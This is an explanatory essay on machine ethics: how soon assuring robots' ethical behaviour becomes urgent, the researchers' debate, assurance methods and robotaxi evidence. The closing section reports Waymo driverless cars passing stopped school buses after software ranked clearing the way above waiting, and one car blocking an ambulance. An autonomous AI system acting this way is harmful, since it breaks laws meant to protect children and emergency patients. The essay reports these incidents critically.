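# When does assuring the ethical behaviour of robots become urgent?

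## What does it mean to assure that a robot behaves ethically?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines themselves behave ethically. It took shape in the early 2000s among researchers who expected machines to act more and more without a person approving each step. Philosophers in the field ask what a machine ought to do, and engineers try to build one that does it. Many of the hardest cases involve robots, because they share space with people and can injure them by mistake. People disagree about how soon anyone will need the results, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions.

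### Robots and autonomy

A robot is a physical machine that senses, decides and acts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in its vocabulary standard *Robotics* (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. Few robots look like people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* counts autonomous cars and planes as robots, and notes that a typical industrial robot follows a fixed script with very little sensing. The robots that matter here sense and decide much more. A driverless car monitors traffic and decides when to turn. A care robot moves around someone's home, fetches things and reminds them to take their pills.

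Autonomy is the degree to which a machine acts without a person approving each decision. ISO also treats it as a matter of degree, and suggests judging it for a given application by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people. In ethics, the word has an older meaning, a person's right to run their own life. Both meanings apply to care robots, so "the patient's autonomy" below always refers to that right.

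Hardly any robot acts entirely unsupervised. *Machine Ethics* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues, 2019) calls the usual arrangement "supervised autonomy", in which the machine makes the low-level decisions while a person monitors it and can intervene. A driverless car supervised this way brakes for a cyclist without asking anyone, though an operator may be able to stop the car. In the simulated care home that Ramanayake and Nallur built to study such choices in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), an off-site care worker reviews the robot's records several times a week. Reviews like these can correct a robot's habits but can't undo its past actions. No operator has time to approve an emergency stop either, so the robot has to get some decisions right on its own.

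### Robot ethics and machine ethics

Robot ethics is the ethics of the people who design, sell, operate and regulate robots. It covers questions such as whether a company should sell a care robot that films its owner. Machine ethics is about how the robot itself should behave, for example when its owner refuses a pill. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), one of the field's early papers, drew a similar distinction between what people do with their computers and what the machines themselves do. According to Winfield and colleagues, robot ethics is by far the larger branch.

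Some authors use "robot ethics" for both subjects. The two overlap in practice, since a robot that behaves badly does so because of what people built, bought or permitted. Machine ethics leaves the responsibility with those people but also studies the machine's own conduct.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

"Ethical" can mean very different things when applied to a machine. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted these meanings using a scheme he had first published in 2006. Most later writers have adopted the scheme or argued with it.

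The weakest category is the ethical impact agent, any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey used in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders even though nothing in its programming has to do with ethics.

An implicit ethical agent is a machine designed to avoid unethical outcomes without reasoning about ethics. For example, a cash machine checks that the customer has the money, pays out the right amount and often caps the day's withdrawals. Its designers worked out what honest dealing requires and programmed the machine accordingly.

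An explicit ethical agent represents ethical rules or principles and uses them to choose its actions. Moor illustrated this with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three ranked laws (don't harm humans, obey them, protect yourself) before they act. He described explicit ethical agents as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", and expected them to resolve conflicts between principles reasonably.

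A full ethical agent can make and justify general moral judgements, as a normal adult human can. Moor reserved this category for beings with consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, having thoughts about something), and he doubted that robots would qualify in the foreseeable future.

Winfield and colleagues see a fairly small step from impact agents to implicit ones, a much bigger one to explicit agents, and then a "huge gulf" before full agents. They want every driverless car and care robot to be at least an implicit ethical agent. Moor thought that stopping there was to be "content with too little", and made explicit agents the target. Researchers still disagree, understandably, about where implicit ends and explicit begins. A programmer could hard-code "if the patient refuses, wait an hour" or have the robot derive it from a stored principle, and a bystander would see the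 same behaviour. Full ethical agents can be left out of the discussion, because a robot doesn't need free will to handle a refusal decently.

### More than product safety

Allen and colleagues compare a robot that catches fire to a toaster that does, since both are bad products. They add that trusting a multipurpose machine that operates away from its designers and owners takes "something more than traditional product safety". A robot that gives out medicine shows what else might be needed.

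Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, programmed a humanoid robot called Nao to remind a patient to take a medication. Nao can find the patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email an overseer, typically a doctor. The patient is a competent adult and may say no. The robot has three duties to balance:

- making sure that the patient gets the benefit of the medicine
- preventing the harm that might follow from missing it
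- respecting the patient's autonomy, which too many reminders, or too hasty a report to the doctor, would violate

Before the robot starts, the overseer enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to develop, the most good the dose could do, and how long before that good is lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty, and the levels change as time passes. It reminds the patient again when its ethical principle ranks reminding above not reminding. It emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

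The two researchers gave a learning algorithm cases in which people had already judged the right decision, and the algorithm derived the principle from them. Under this principle, a health care robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare, and should otherwise accept it.

A robot could pass every test for collisions, trapped fingers and wrong doses and still treat a competent adult badly, for example by repeating its pill reminder every two minutes or emailing the doctor the first time the person refuses.

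Some critics dismiss the ethical robots built so far as "safety plus" machines, which only extend safe behaviour. Winfield and colleagues reply that an act can both keep someone safe and be moral, as when a passer-by stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. But a critic can still call this safety, since safety and ethics both recommend the same act. The refused pill seems a better reply, because respecting the refusal can mean accepting a small risk to health that a pure safety rule would remove.

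The right answer in this case is also unsettled. In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, a resident snoozes the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the medicine is still untouched. It can report this to the care worker at once, which puts the resident's wellbeing ahead of their choice. It can log the missed dose and reset its timer, which puts their choice first. Or it can remind the resident again, a compromise that turns into the logging option if repeated. Ethicists don't all agree either. When Anderson and Anderson put a later system's decisions to five ethicists, agreement ranged from 75% to 100% across areas. Agreement was lowest on whether to accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change the patient's mind.

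### What assurance adds to design

Assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence in how a system will behave in use. Suppose a care robot handled refusals well in every trial its engineers watched. A hospital manager wants to know whether it will do so next year, on a ward the engineers have never seen, with patients who mumble. Producing evidence to answer the manager is a separate job from building the robot. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a joint standard on the vocabulary of assurance, likewise separates achieving a claim about a system from showing that the system achieves it.

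*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) divides the work into specifying what the system should do in a given situation, verifying that it does so, and validating that the specification is what people want. It also considers who the evidence is for. Evidence that satisfies one group may be useless to another, because developers need to find the remaining faults, users need to know how far to trust the machine, and regulators and insurers need to know who is liable.

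Assurance usually takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Narrower claims support a main claim, and each narrower claim rests on test results, analyses or records. Safety engineers have written such arguments for decades, and the British offshore oil industry adopted them after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, extend the method from safety to ethical acceptability, using an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre as an example. The narrower claims become ethical ones: that the service benefits people, does them no unjustified harm, respects their autonomy, and spreads its benefits and risks fairly. Nobody affected by the service should be able to reasonably object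 to it, presumably including pedestrians who bear some of the risk and never take a ride. New evidence can still defeat even a good case.

A prototype care robot shows how assurance can catch a fault in a design whose parts all look sound. The ALMI project built it to help people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) set out some of its rules in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes. If it finds the user lying on the floor, it must also call for help, but if the user doesn't agree to the call, it must hold off for a set number of minutes. Few people would object to either rule, since the first protects the user's life and the second respects the user's wishes.

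The researchers translated the rules into a formal language and used a model checker, a program that works through the possible sequences of events, to look for conflicts between them. It found one, which arises when the user falls and refuses help, starting the ban on calling, and the smoke alarm sounds soon afterwards. The fire rule then requires a call within two minutes while the fall rule still forbids it, so no robot could obey both. One fix is to shorten the ban to one minute, which always leaves time for the fire call. The model checker can find such a sequence even if no designer has thought of it.

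It covers only the rules, though, and cannot establish that the robot will tell a fall from a nap on the carpet, which takes evidence about cameras and software in real homes. It also cannot settle whether a refusal from someone with a cognitive impairment should block a call for help. That question belongs to validation, and the people to ask are patients, families, doctors and lawyers.

The work also grows quickly as rules are added, because each pair of rules has to be compared. Three rules make three pairs. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes nine rules for a humanoid robot that looks after diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre, which make 36 pairs. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that fitting a driverless car to the ethics of one region would take nearly 200 rules, which make almost 20,000 pairs. Software can compare the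 rules, but people still have to decide how to resolve each conflict it finds, and agreeing on that may well take longer than the comparison.

### When a problem counts as urgent

A problem in assuring that robots behave ethically is urgent when its lead time is at least as long as the time left until its date of need. The lead time runs from the start of research on the problem to the point where regulators and robot makers have a method they can use. The date of need is when robots that would cause serious harm without that method enter use.

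The urgency of assuring a robot's behaviour depends on how long the work will take as well as how soon the robot will arrive. If care robots able to overrule a patient's refusal will reach ordinary homes in twenty years, and a trustworthy way of assuring their judgement would take twenty years to develop, test and turn into standards, that work is urgent today. If another kind of robot will arrive in five years and needs only an existing test, which engineers could adapt in two, work on it could wait three years. These figures are invented, but they show how work on the more distant problem can need to start first.

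The urgency of assuring a robot's ethical behaviour depends on both when the robot will be in use and how long the assurance will take to develop. Winfield and colleagues call explicitly ethical machines "neither inevitable nor imminent", and conclude that rules for governing them are less urgent than rules for implicit ones. They may be right, but their conclusion also assumes that the governance of explicit machines won't take unusually long to work out. A successful laboratory demonstration doesn't complete that work, because a regulator may still have nothing to apply. Driverless cars and care robots also need different methods at different times, so there is no single date by which assurance is needed for all robots.

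Since 2006, some researchers have treated the ethical behaviour of robots as a current engineering task because machines already make choices that affect people. Others think it will become a problem in ten to twenty years, when robots act with far more autonomy.

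## Why have researchers disagreed about how soon the problem arrives?

In 2006 two groups looked at much the same technology and set different priorities. Allen and colleagues asked whether it was too soon to build moral decision-making into machines, and answered, "We don't think so." In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio presented the work of more than 50 scientists and technologists, who had set aside the robot's own ethics and concentrated on the people who design, make and use robots. Other researchers have since argued for starting a long research programme early, for treating simple and sophisticated ethical machines separately, or for keeping moral machines off the market. Much of the disagreement, though not all, arises because researchers have different machines in mind.

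### Machines that already decide

Allen and colleagues argued from small steps that engineers were already taking, not from a forecast. "We're not futurists," they wrote, and they didn't know whether the apparent barriers to AI were real. Their main example was the driverless train, which London Underground first tested in April 1964. By 2006 computers were driving Central Line trains through stations, with a human driver still in the cab. Allen and colleagues imagined a driverless train out of control, with five workers on one branch of the track and a child on the other, and asked whether its software should take that difference into account. They conceded that the trains of the day didn't take ethics into account, and that engineers considered them safer than trains with human drivers, but expected such dilemmas to become more likely as rail networks grew more complex.

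Their other main argument is that perhaps nobody fully understands how a modern machine will respond to a new combination of inputs, because hundreds of engineers contribute to it and different companies build its parts. Designers can't decide in advance how the machine should respond to a situation they can't foresee, so it needs some way to judge its own options. The authors called this "ethical subroutines", a phrase from *Star Trek*. Here they moved from asking for implicit ethical agents to asking for explicit ones.

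They also described how Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and found, near the Pacific coast, that a petrol station wouldn't accept his credit card. The card company's computer had flagged his account after detecting a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, with none along the way. Allen phoned the company, and a person listened to his explanation and removed the flag. They admitted that a tank of fuel isn't of great moral importance, but asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

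These examples show that by 2006 machines were making decisions that affected people, but they give less support to the idea that the machines needed ethics of their own. The runaway train was hypothetical, and a phone call to a human solved the problem with the card. The argument about prediction is better, but it also applies to an ethical subroutine, which is one more component that may interact with the others in ways its designers don't expect.

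The authors accepted that moral machines might turn out to have clear limits, in which case they wanted people to rely on the machines less and intervene more. That seems a good reason to start early, since it is easier to act on a limit before a railway or hospital depends on the machine. They also expected that companies could use machines capable of moral decisions in settings that would otherwise be too risky. If they were right, progress in machine ethics would itself shorten the time people have to make sure it works.

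### Designers first

Veruggio's group, which worked under the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), looked only a decade ahead because it thought it couldn't reasonably foresee developments in robotics beyond that. It considered consciousness, free will, a sense of dignity and emotions in robots "premature", and it set aside whether people owe robots respect or rights. It knew of papers on giving moral values to robots' decisions, but chose not to examine the subject in the first version of its plan.

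Veruggio still headed the passage on scope "Near Future Urgency", and he opened the paper by recalling that nuclear physicists, bioengineers and computer scientists had faced up to ethics only under pressure from troubling events or public concern. He wanted roboticists to begin sooner. He also thought that nobody could lay the foundations for ethics in a robot's control system until the ethics of robot makers had taken root in society.

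Nearly everything that Veruggio's group listed as "premature" concerns full ethical agents. Allen and colleagues had also set aside the question of whether a machine could be genuinely moral, so Veruggio's reason for waiting doesn't count against the machines they proposed. His group's choice of priorities was defensible, but it didn't show that explicit ethical agents were more than a decade away.

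It is also hard to find anyone who put the problem ten to twenty years off. Both numbers appear in Veruggio's paper, but as planning periods rather than predictions of when trouble would arrive. The ethical plan covered a decade, and EURON's separate technical roadmap set out robotics research for the next 20 years. An undated HistoryNet article that treated 2015 as the future carried a forecast that the first autonomous robot soldiers could enter service by the 2030s, but the forecast didn't cover when a robot would need to reason about ethics. "Ten to twenty years" is better read as a way of saying "not yet" than as a considered estimate.

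Even "long-term" didn't have a settled meaning. Veruggio reported that the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui had sorted roboticists into those with no interest in ethics, those with short-term concerns and those with long-term ones. The long-term concerns included the technological gap between rich and poor countries, which already existed in 2006.

### A long programme begun early

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued both that the work will take a long time and that it should start now. He began studying ethical robots in 2006 with money from the US Department of Defense, according to *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014). He hypothesized that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In notes published by The World (2013), he wrote that robotics researchers had concentrated on whether military robots carry out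 their missions safely, and that "it is now time" to work on whether they comply with the laws of war.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin started from how badly people behave in battle. He cited a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% of them reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Arkin argued that a robot needn't protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. He added that it needn't feel anger or fear, and that it could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow.

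The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short of ethical standards, but it can't show that robots would do better. That depends on whether a robot can tell a fighter from a civilian or from someone trying to surrender, which Arkin counted among the "daunting problems" still to solve. Researchers also had to turn treaties into something a machine could reason with in real time, make sure its behaviour stayed within fixed ethical limits, and decide who would be responsible for what it did. Arkin called his own first steps "very preliminary".

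People sometimes quote Arkin as saying that this is "not a short-term research agenda". The words seem to come from a talk, since they appear in what looks like an edited transcript, and the events he called recent suggest that he spoke in 2013. The talk was most likely part of a public debate at Georgia Tech on 18 November 2013 between Arkin and the philosopher Rob Sparrow, a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). The video is available through ICRAC's *Georgia Tech "TechDebate"* (2013).

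In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin judged that robots could outperform soldiers in obeying the laws of war, "but not soon and not easily". In *Counterpoint* (2015), he wrote that building such systems would take "a mid- to long-term research agenda". He didn't estimate how many years this would take in either paper, or when he made the same point in spoken remarks. He did mention ten years in those remarks, but he was describing a Defense Department policy that, as he understood it, held back certain kinds of lethal robot for at least that long.

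He argued for starting early because the work would be slow and because weapons with some autonomy were already in service, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which can search for, track and fire on targets by itself. These reasons make the problem urgent even if nobody knows when more capable robots will arrive. None of the other authors discussed here relies as much on lead time. Most argue about when the robots will arrive, or whether they should be built.

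Arkin also supported a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous robots until they could meet international standards. This would postpone the need for ethical assurance until the research had caught up, but only if armies complied. He opposed an outright ban partly because it "seems unenforceable even if enacted", and a moratorium seems unlikely to be much easier to enforce.

His ambitions for the robots themselves were modest. He told army researchers in 2014 that there was no way to give these systems human moral reasoning "any time soon", and McNally also reports him saying that he didn't know how to program a robot to be good but did know how to constrain one. He wanted to use armed robots only in narrow missions, such as clearing a room or guarding a perimeter, where designers could spell out the right conduct. He called this "bounded morality", a term that Allen and colleagues had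 used for a machine that behaves inoffensively as long as it meets only the kinds of situation its designers predicted. Even in these missions, a person had to make some of the moral judgements. Arkin explained in an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that a human decides how militarily important a target is, and the robot uses that judgement to work out whether the damage would be excessive.

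The project ended around 2010 after four years, although Arkin considered the research a long-term task. It produced a prototype that he tested in simulation and never meant for use in the field. He later adapted the ideas for a robot that mediates between patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers.

### Separate timetables

In 2019, Winfield and colleagues divided the problem and wanted robot makers to start at once on one part, implicit ethical design. Makers would assess the ethical risks of each robot and then redesign it to reduce them. Winfield and colleagues pointed to a British standard for such assessments, BS 8611, and to standards on transparency, privacy and bias that the engineers' association IEEE was drafting.

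They thought assuring explicit ethical agents could wait, because they knew of only five laboratory demonstrations and no machine in everyday use. But they expected these machines to need heavier oversight if they ever arrived. A panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society would examine the robot's ethical rules, or the cases from which it had learned them. People would then review every ethical decision the robot made during a probationary period.

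They also wrote in 2019 that a machine that could reliably recognise a real dilemma and choose between two bad outcomes was "far beyond the state of the art", and that the trolley problem shouldn't influence the design of driverless cars or any other autonomous system. Allen and colleagues, by contrast, had offered the trolley problem as a possible first frontier for the field. But rejecting the example doesn't refute Allen and colleagues' argument about prediction, because a care robot can meet situations that its designers didn't foresee without ever having to choose whom to kill.

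Alan Winfield has kept to this ranking even though he thinks ethical robots are possible. He once wrote that robots cannot be ethical, but in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013) he said he had "completely changed" his mind, and he later built some. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, still called robot ethics "a much more pressing concern" than machine ethics, because companies were rapidly developing driverless cars, robots for assisted living and smart toys, while machine ethics was still basic research by a very small community. He said there were no ethical robots in the real world and probably wouldn't be any "for some years". In March 2026 he was still working on robot ethics, and he discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

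"Some years" is as vague as the other estimates. His claim that explicit ethical agents aren't inevitable is more interesting. If people could decline to build them, the timing of the need would depend partly on their choices, and the need might never arise.

Winfield's position also depends on what counts as an implicit ethical agent, a term he now uses very broadly. His example in the 2025 talk was an airline's blunt plastic knife, which can't sense or decide anything. If a plastic knife qualifies, then asking for every robot to be an implicit ethical agent comes close to asking for careful design. Hardly anyone would object to that, and the strongest critics of moral machines want it too.

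### Whether robots need moral reasoning at all

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, asked whether anyone had given a good reason to build robots that reason about ethics. By an "artificial moral agent" they meant a robot that does its own moral reasoning about a situation, without input from a person at the time, and that goes beyond decisions about safety. In the terms used here they were arguing against explicit ethical agents. They went through the reasons that machine ethicists had offered and rejected every one. A year later eight people in the field answered them in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. The eight disagreed with one another about much of it, and agreed mainly that the research is worth doing.

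The argument most relevant to timing came from some machine ethicists, who said that robots will inevitably end up in morally charged situations and so will need moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that being in such a situation is different from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog works among frail people, and its trainers make sure that it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. They also described Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator when the caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. The operator makes the decision, even though lives depend on the system.

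Susan and Michael Anderson replied that the critics had misunderstood what was supposed to be inevitable. They expected machines to act on their own in ways that matter ethically, and thought this made machine ethics necessary. But they had never claimed that machines would take over every moral role, and they wanted people to stay in charge where the ethics is in dispute. The philosopher Fabio Fossa doubted that the task can be separated from the role. He argued that if a job calls for moral agency when a person does it, handing it to an autonomous machine also hands over the moral role. Ben Byford, who makes a podcast on machine ethics, pointed out that a person often can't decide in time. He cited research suggesting that it may be too optimistic to expect the occupant of an automated car to stay alert.

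Byford is right that Corti is an easy case, since the operator has time to think. A driverless car often has to act before anyone could be asked, so it must decide by itself. Its designers could still work out beforehand that it should brake for anything the size of a child. Because a fixed rule like that will run faster than a program that weighs up principles, the need for speed alone favours good implicit design.

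van Wynsberghe and Robbins also rejected the claim that robots need moral reasoning in order to avoid hurting people. Engineers put guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors, and people don't take chainsaws into day-care centres. If every possible harm called for moral reasoning, they added, so would a kettle connected to the internet, because it might leak its owner's data. To the argument about prediction they gave a similar answer. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, may have no idea what move it will make next, but this is no ethical problem because all it can do is play Go. They would manage unpredictable robots in the same way, by restricting where people use them.

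The best reply comes from Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots. In a paper with colleagues, he rejected the claim that moral machines are inevitable but expected a worldwide shortage of carers to make them necessary. He argued that good care depends on decisions a carer makes on the spot, based on what a particular person values. A robot that can't work out that an old woman needs company may keep her fed and safe while she grows lonely. He thought surgical robots shouldn't reason this way, because an ethical decision that interfered with an operation could injure the patient, and that care robots should do so only within situations that people have defined in advance.

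A good settings menu, filled in by the patient or a relative, might do much of this. It would probably cover bedtimes and the number of reminders, but not the day when the patient's wishes conflict in a way nobody thought to ask about. The need for explicit ethical reasoning, if there is one, therefore seems greatest where the robot has time to reason and nobody is available to ask, a situation more like a private home at night than a runaway train.

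Some researchers have also claimed that machines might reason about morality better than people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins objected that this assumes an agreed standard of moral truth, and that if good moral judgement requires emotions, robots were nowhere near having them. The Andersons had already answered the point about emotions in Scientific American. They wrote that feelings often lead people to act badly, and that a properly trained machine could perceive human emotions and allow for them without having any. The objection about standards is harder to answer in general, but it is weaker against Arkin, who wanted to judge his robots by the laws of war. Those laws are written down, and people can compare how often soldiers and machines break them even if they disagree about moral philosophy.

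Both critics also worried about how such machines would affect people. Someone who hands moral decisions to a robot may lose the habit of making them. If an old man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, fetching it might be a misuse of the robot, but refusing might restrict his freedom. They also thought that calling a robot "moral" invites its owner to believe that it cares. They proposed the term "safe robots" instead, and asked for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

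Some people who favour the research share part of this concern. Cave and colleagues, in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019), found good reasons to pursue the field but listed four kinds of risk, which Winfield and colleagues took up in their own paper:

- Ethical machines might fail, or someone might turn them into unethical ones.
- They might push aside value systems other than the one built into them.
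- Their makers might create machines that are themselves owed moral concern.
- People who rely on them might lose some of their own moral agency.

The first of these should worry a regulator soonest, since it could happen with quite a simple robot. The third depends on machines far more advanced than any that Poulsen or Arkin proposed. None of the four is a reason to delay research, and a developer who wanted to guard against the first would need to study it before selling the robot.

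### Where the disagreement remains

The positions look much closer once implicit and explicit ethical agents are separated.

| Position | Implicit ethical design | Explicit ethical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | Worthwhile, but too little for complex machines | Start research now |
| Veruggio | Part of the designers' present duty | Left out of the first plan |
| Arkin | Constrain armed robots to narrow missions | Start research now, and deploy only once it succeeds |
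| Winfield and colleagues | Start now, for every robot that could do harm | Study it, but its governance is less urgent |
| van Wynsberghe and Robbins | Build "safe robots" | No sales until someone gives a good reason |

Researchers barely disagree about implicit design. Everyone in the table wants robot builders to take care over foreseeable harm, and nobody suggests waiting ten years to begin. But the agreement is less substantial than it looks, because the category ranges from a plastic knife to a car that has to anticipate a child running into the road. Researchers can agree that the car should avoid the child without knowing how to design it to do so, or how to show that it will.

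Researchers also disagree less about explicit reasoning than they seem to, because several of them are discussing different stages of the work. Two critics, van Wynsberghe and Robbins, wanted to stop sales, which they said would give academics time to study the issues. Arkin wanted a moratorium while research continued. In his contribution to the reply to the critics, Winfield defended the research as a scientific question about whether a computer can model moral behaviour, but he remained sceptical about using the results in the real world. None of them thinks all work on explicit ethical agents should stop, but they disagree about how much attention and money it deserves. The two critics complained specifically about how much funding it was receiving.

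Separating the two kinds of agent leaves open how long the research would take. Arkin expected it to be slow, and Winfield still described it as basic research in 2025, but neither estimated how many years it would need. It is therefore hard to say whether work on explicit reasoning can safely wait.

The deepest disagreement is about where people will use robots. Allen and colleagues accepted that a robot with fixed constraints can behave well as long as it stays in situations that its designers predicted. van Wynsberghe and Robbins want to keep robots in those situations, so the two sides differ over whether such restrictions will hold. Allen and colleagues thought that autonomous systems were coming "whether we like it or not", while their critics thought that society could limit robots as it limits chainsaws. Which side is right depends on what companies sell and what regulators allow,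 not on philosophy. A robot that is safe on a fenced factory floor may meet situations in a home kitchen that its designers didn't predict.

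## What ethical decisions do robots already make?

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, provide the best evidence so far on whether people can keep a robot in situations its designers predicted. Companies run thousands of them on public streets, where school buses, ambulances and police officers appear without warning, and bus cameras and bystanders film what happens. There is less evidence about delivery, household and care robots, and armies publish little about how their weapons behave.

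### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo recalled 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, took to be its entire US fleet. The company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, and on those miles they could injure only people outside the car.

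Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless use in Texas by mid-November, compared with Waymo's 1,321 (Teslarati, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026). Registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers, and some of Tesla's robotaxis still had a human safety monitor on board in October (The Standard, *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year*, 2026). In China, Pony.ai reported a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September (Pony AI, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October and had driven more than 390 million kilometres in total (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026).

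A robotaxi decides by itself when to brake, overtake, give way and turn. Waymo employs people who help its cars remotely but don't drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car sends a question when it needs information, a remote assistant answers, and the software can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, though not every car is on the road at once. Nobody watches a particular car continuously, so this supervision is looser than the "supervised autonomy" that Winfield and colleagues described.

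US politicians have started to ask whether that is enough. In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance. In the resulting report, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued that a car with nobody at the wheel needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup.

### Staying stopped for a school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and to stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

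Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had long had a feature that prevents them from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

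The software was therefore ranking two duties, to wait for the children and to let the bus proceed, and it ranked them wrongly. A bus stays still while children board, so the two duties would rarely conflict if the software's predictions were accurate. A check of the rules alone, like the one for the ALMI care robot, could have missed this fault, because it arose from a change in the car's predictions about the bus.

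Allen and colleagues had warned about such surprises and proposed adding ethical subroutines as a remedy. But here, a feature meant to make the car considerate caused it to break the law.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in cars passing stopped buses. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation on 17 October. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on 2 December to file a recall, after comparing the problem with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions. The repaired software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

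The Austin school district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it had done so or planned to. The district was still asking in January 2026, when it had documented 23 illegal passes, and a spokesperson said they had continued after the recall (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo's chief safety officer replied that the company's cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

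One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account is preliminary and comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator.

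Machines that are unsure usually ask a person as a safeguard, but in this case the car would have done better without asking. It behaved no worse than the human drivers around it, since five other vehicles also passed the bus. Matching those drivers is a poor standard for obeying a law that protects children, and an operator can correct its whole fleet, which nobody can do with every driver in Austin.

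NHTSA returned to the problem on 9 November 2026 with a "recall query", an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy worked. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of every encounter, because police can only issue a citation if somebody records the violation. More than a year after the first known case, the regulator was still trying to establish whether the robots obeyed a basic traffic rule.

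### Giving way to ambulances, police and road crews

A self-driving car has to get out of an ambulance's way, rather than stop as it would for a school bus. In March 2026, a Waymo car stood across a road in Austin as an ambulance tried to reach a deadly shooting. The car inched forward without clearing the route, and a police officer eventually got in and drove it away, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. The head of the local ambulance service said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds, and he didn't believe the delay had affected any patient.

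Moving the car by hand worked because it had a steering wheel. Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached manual controls. That is one reason NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's certification on the day it entered commercial service (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). An officer who found one blocking a street couldn't simply climb in and drive it away.

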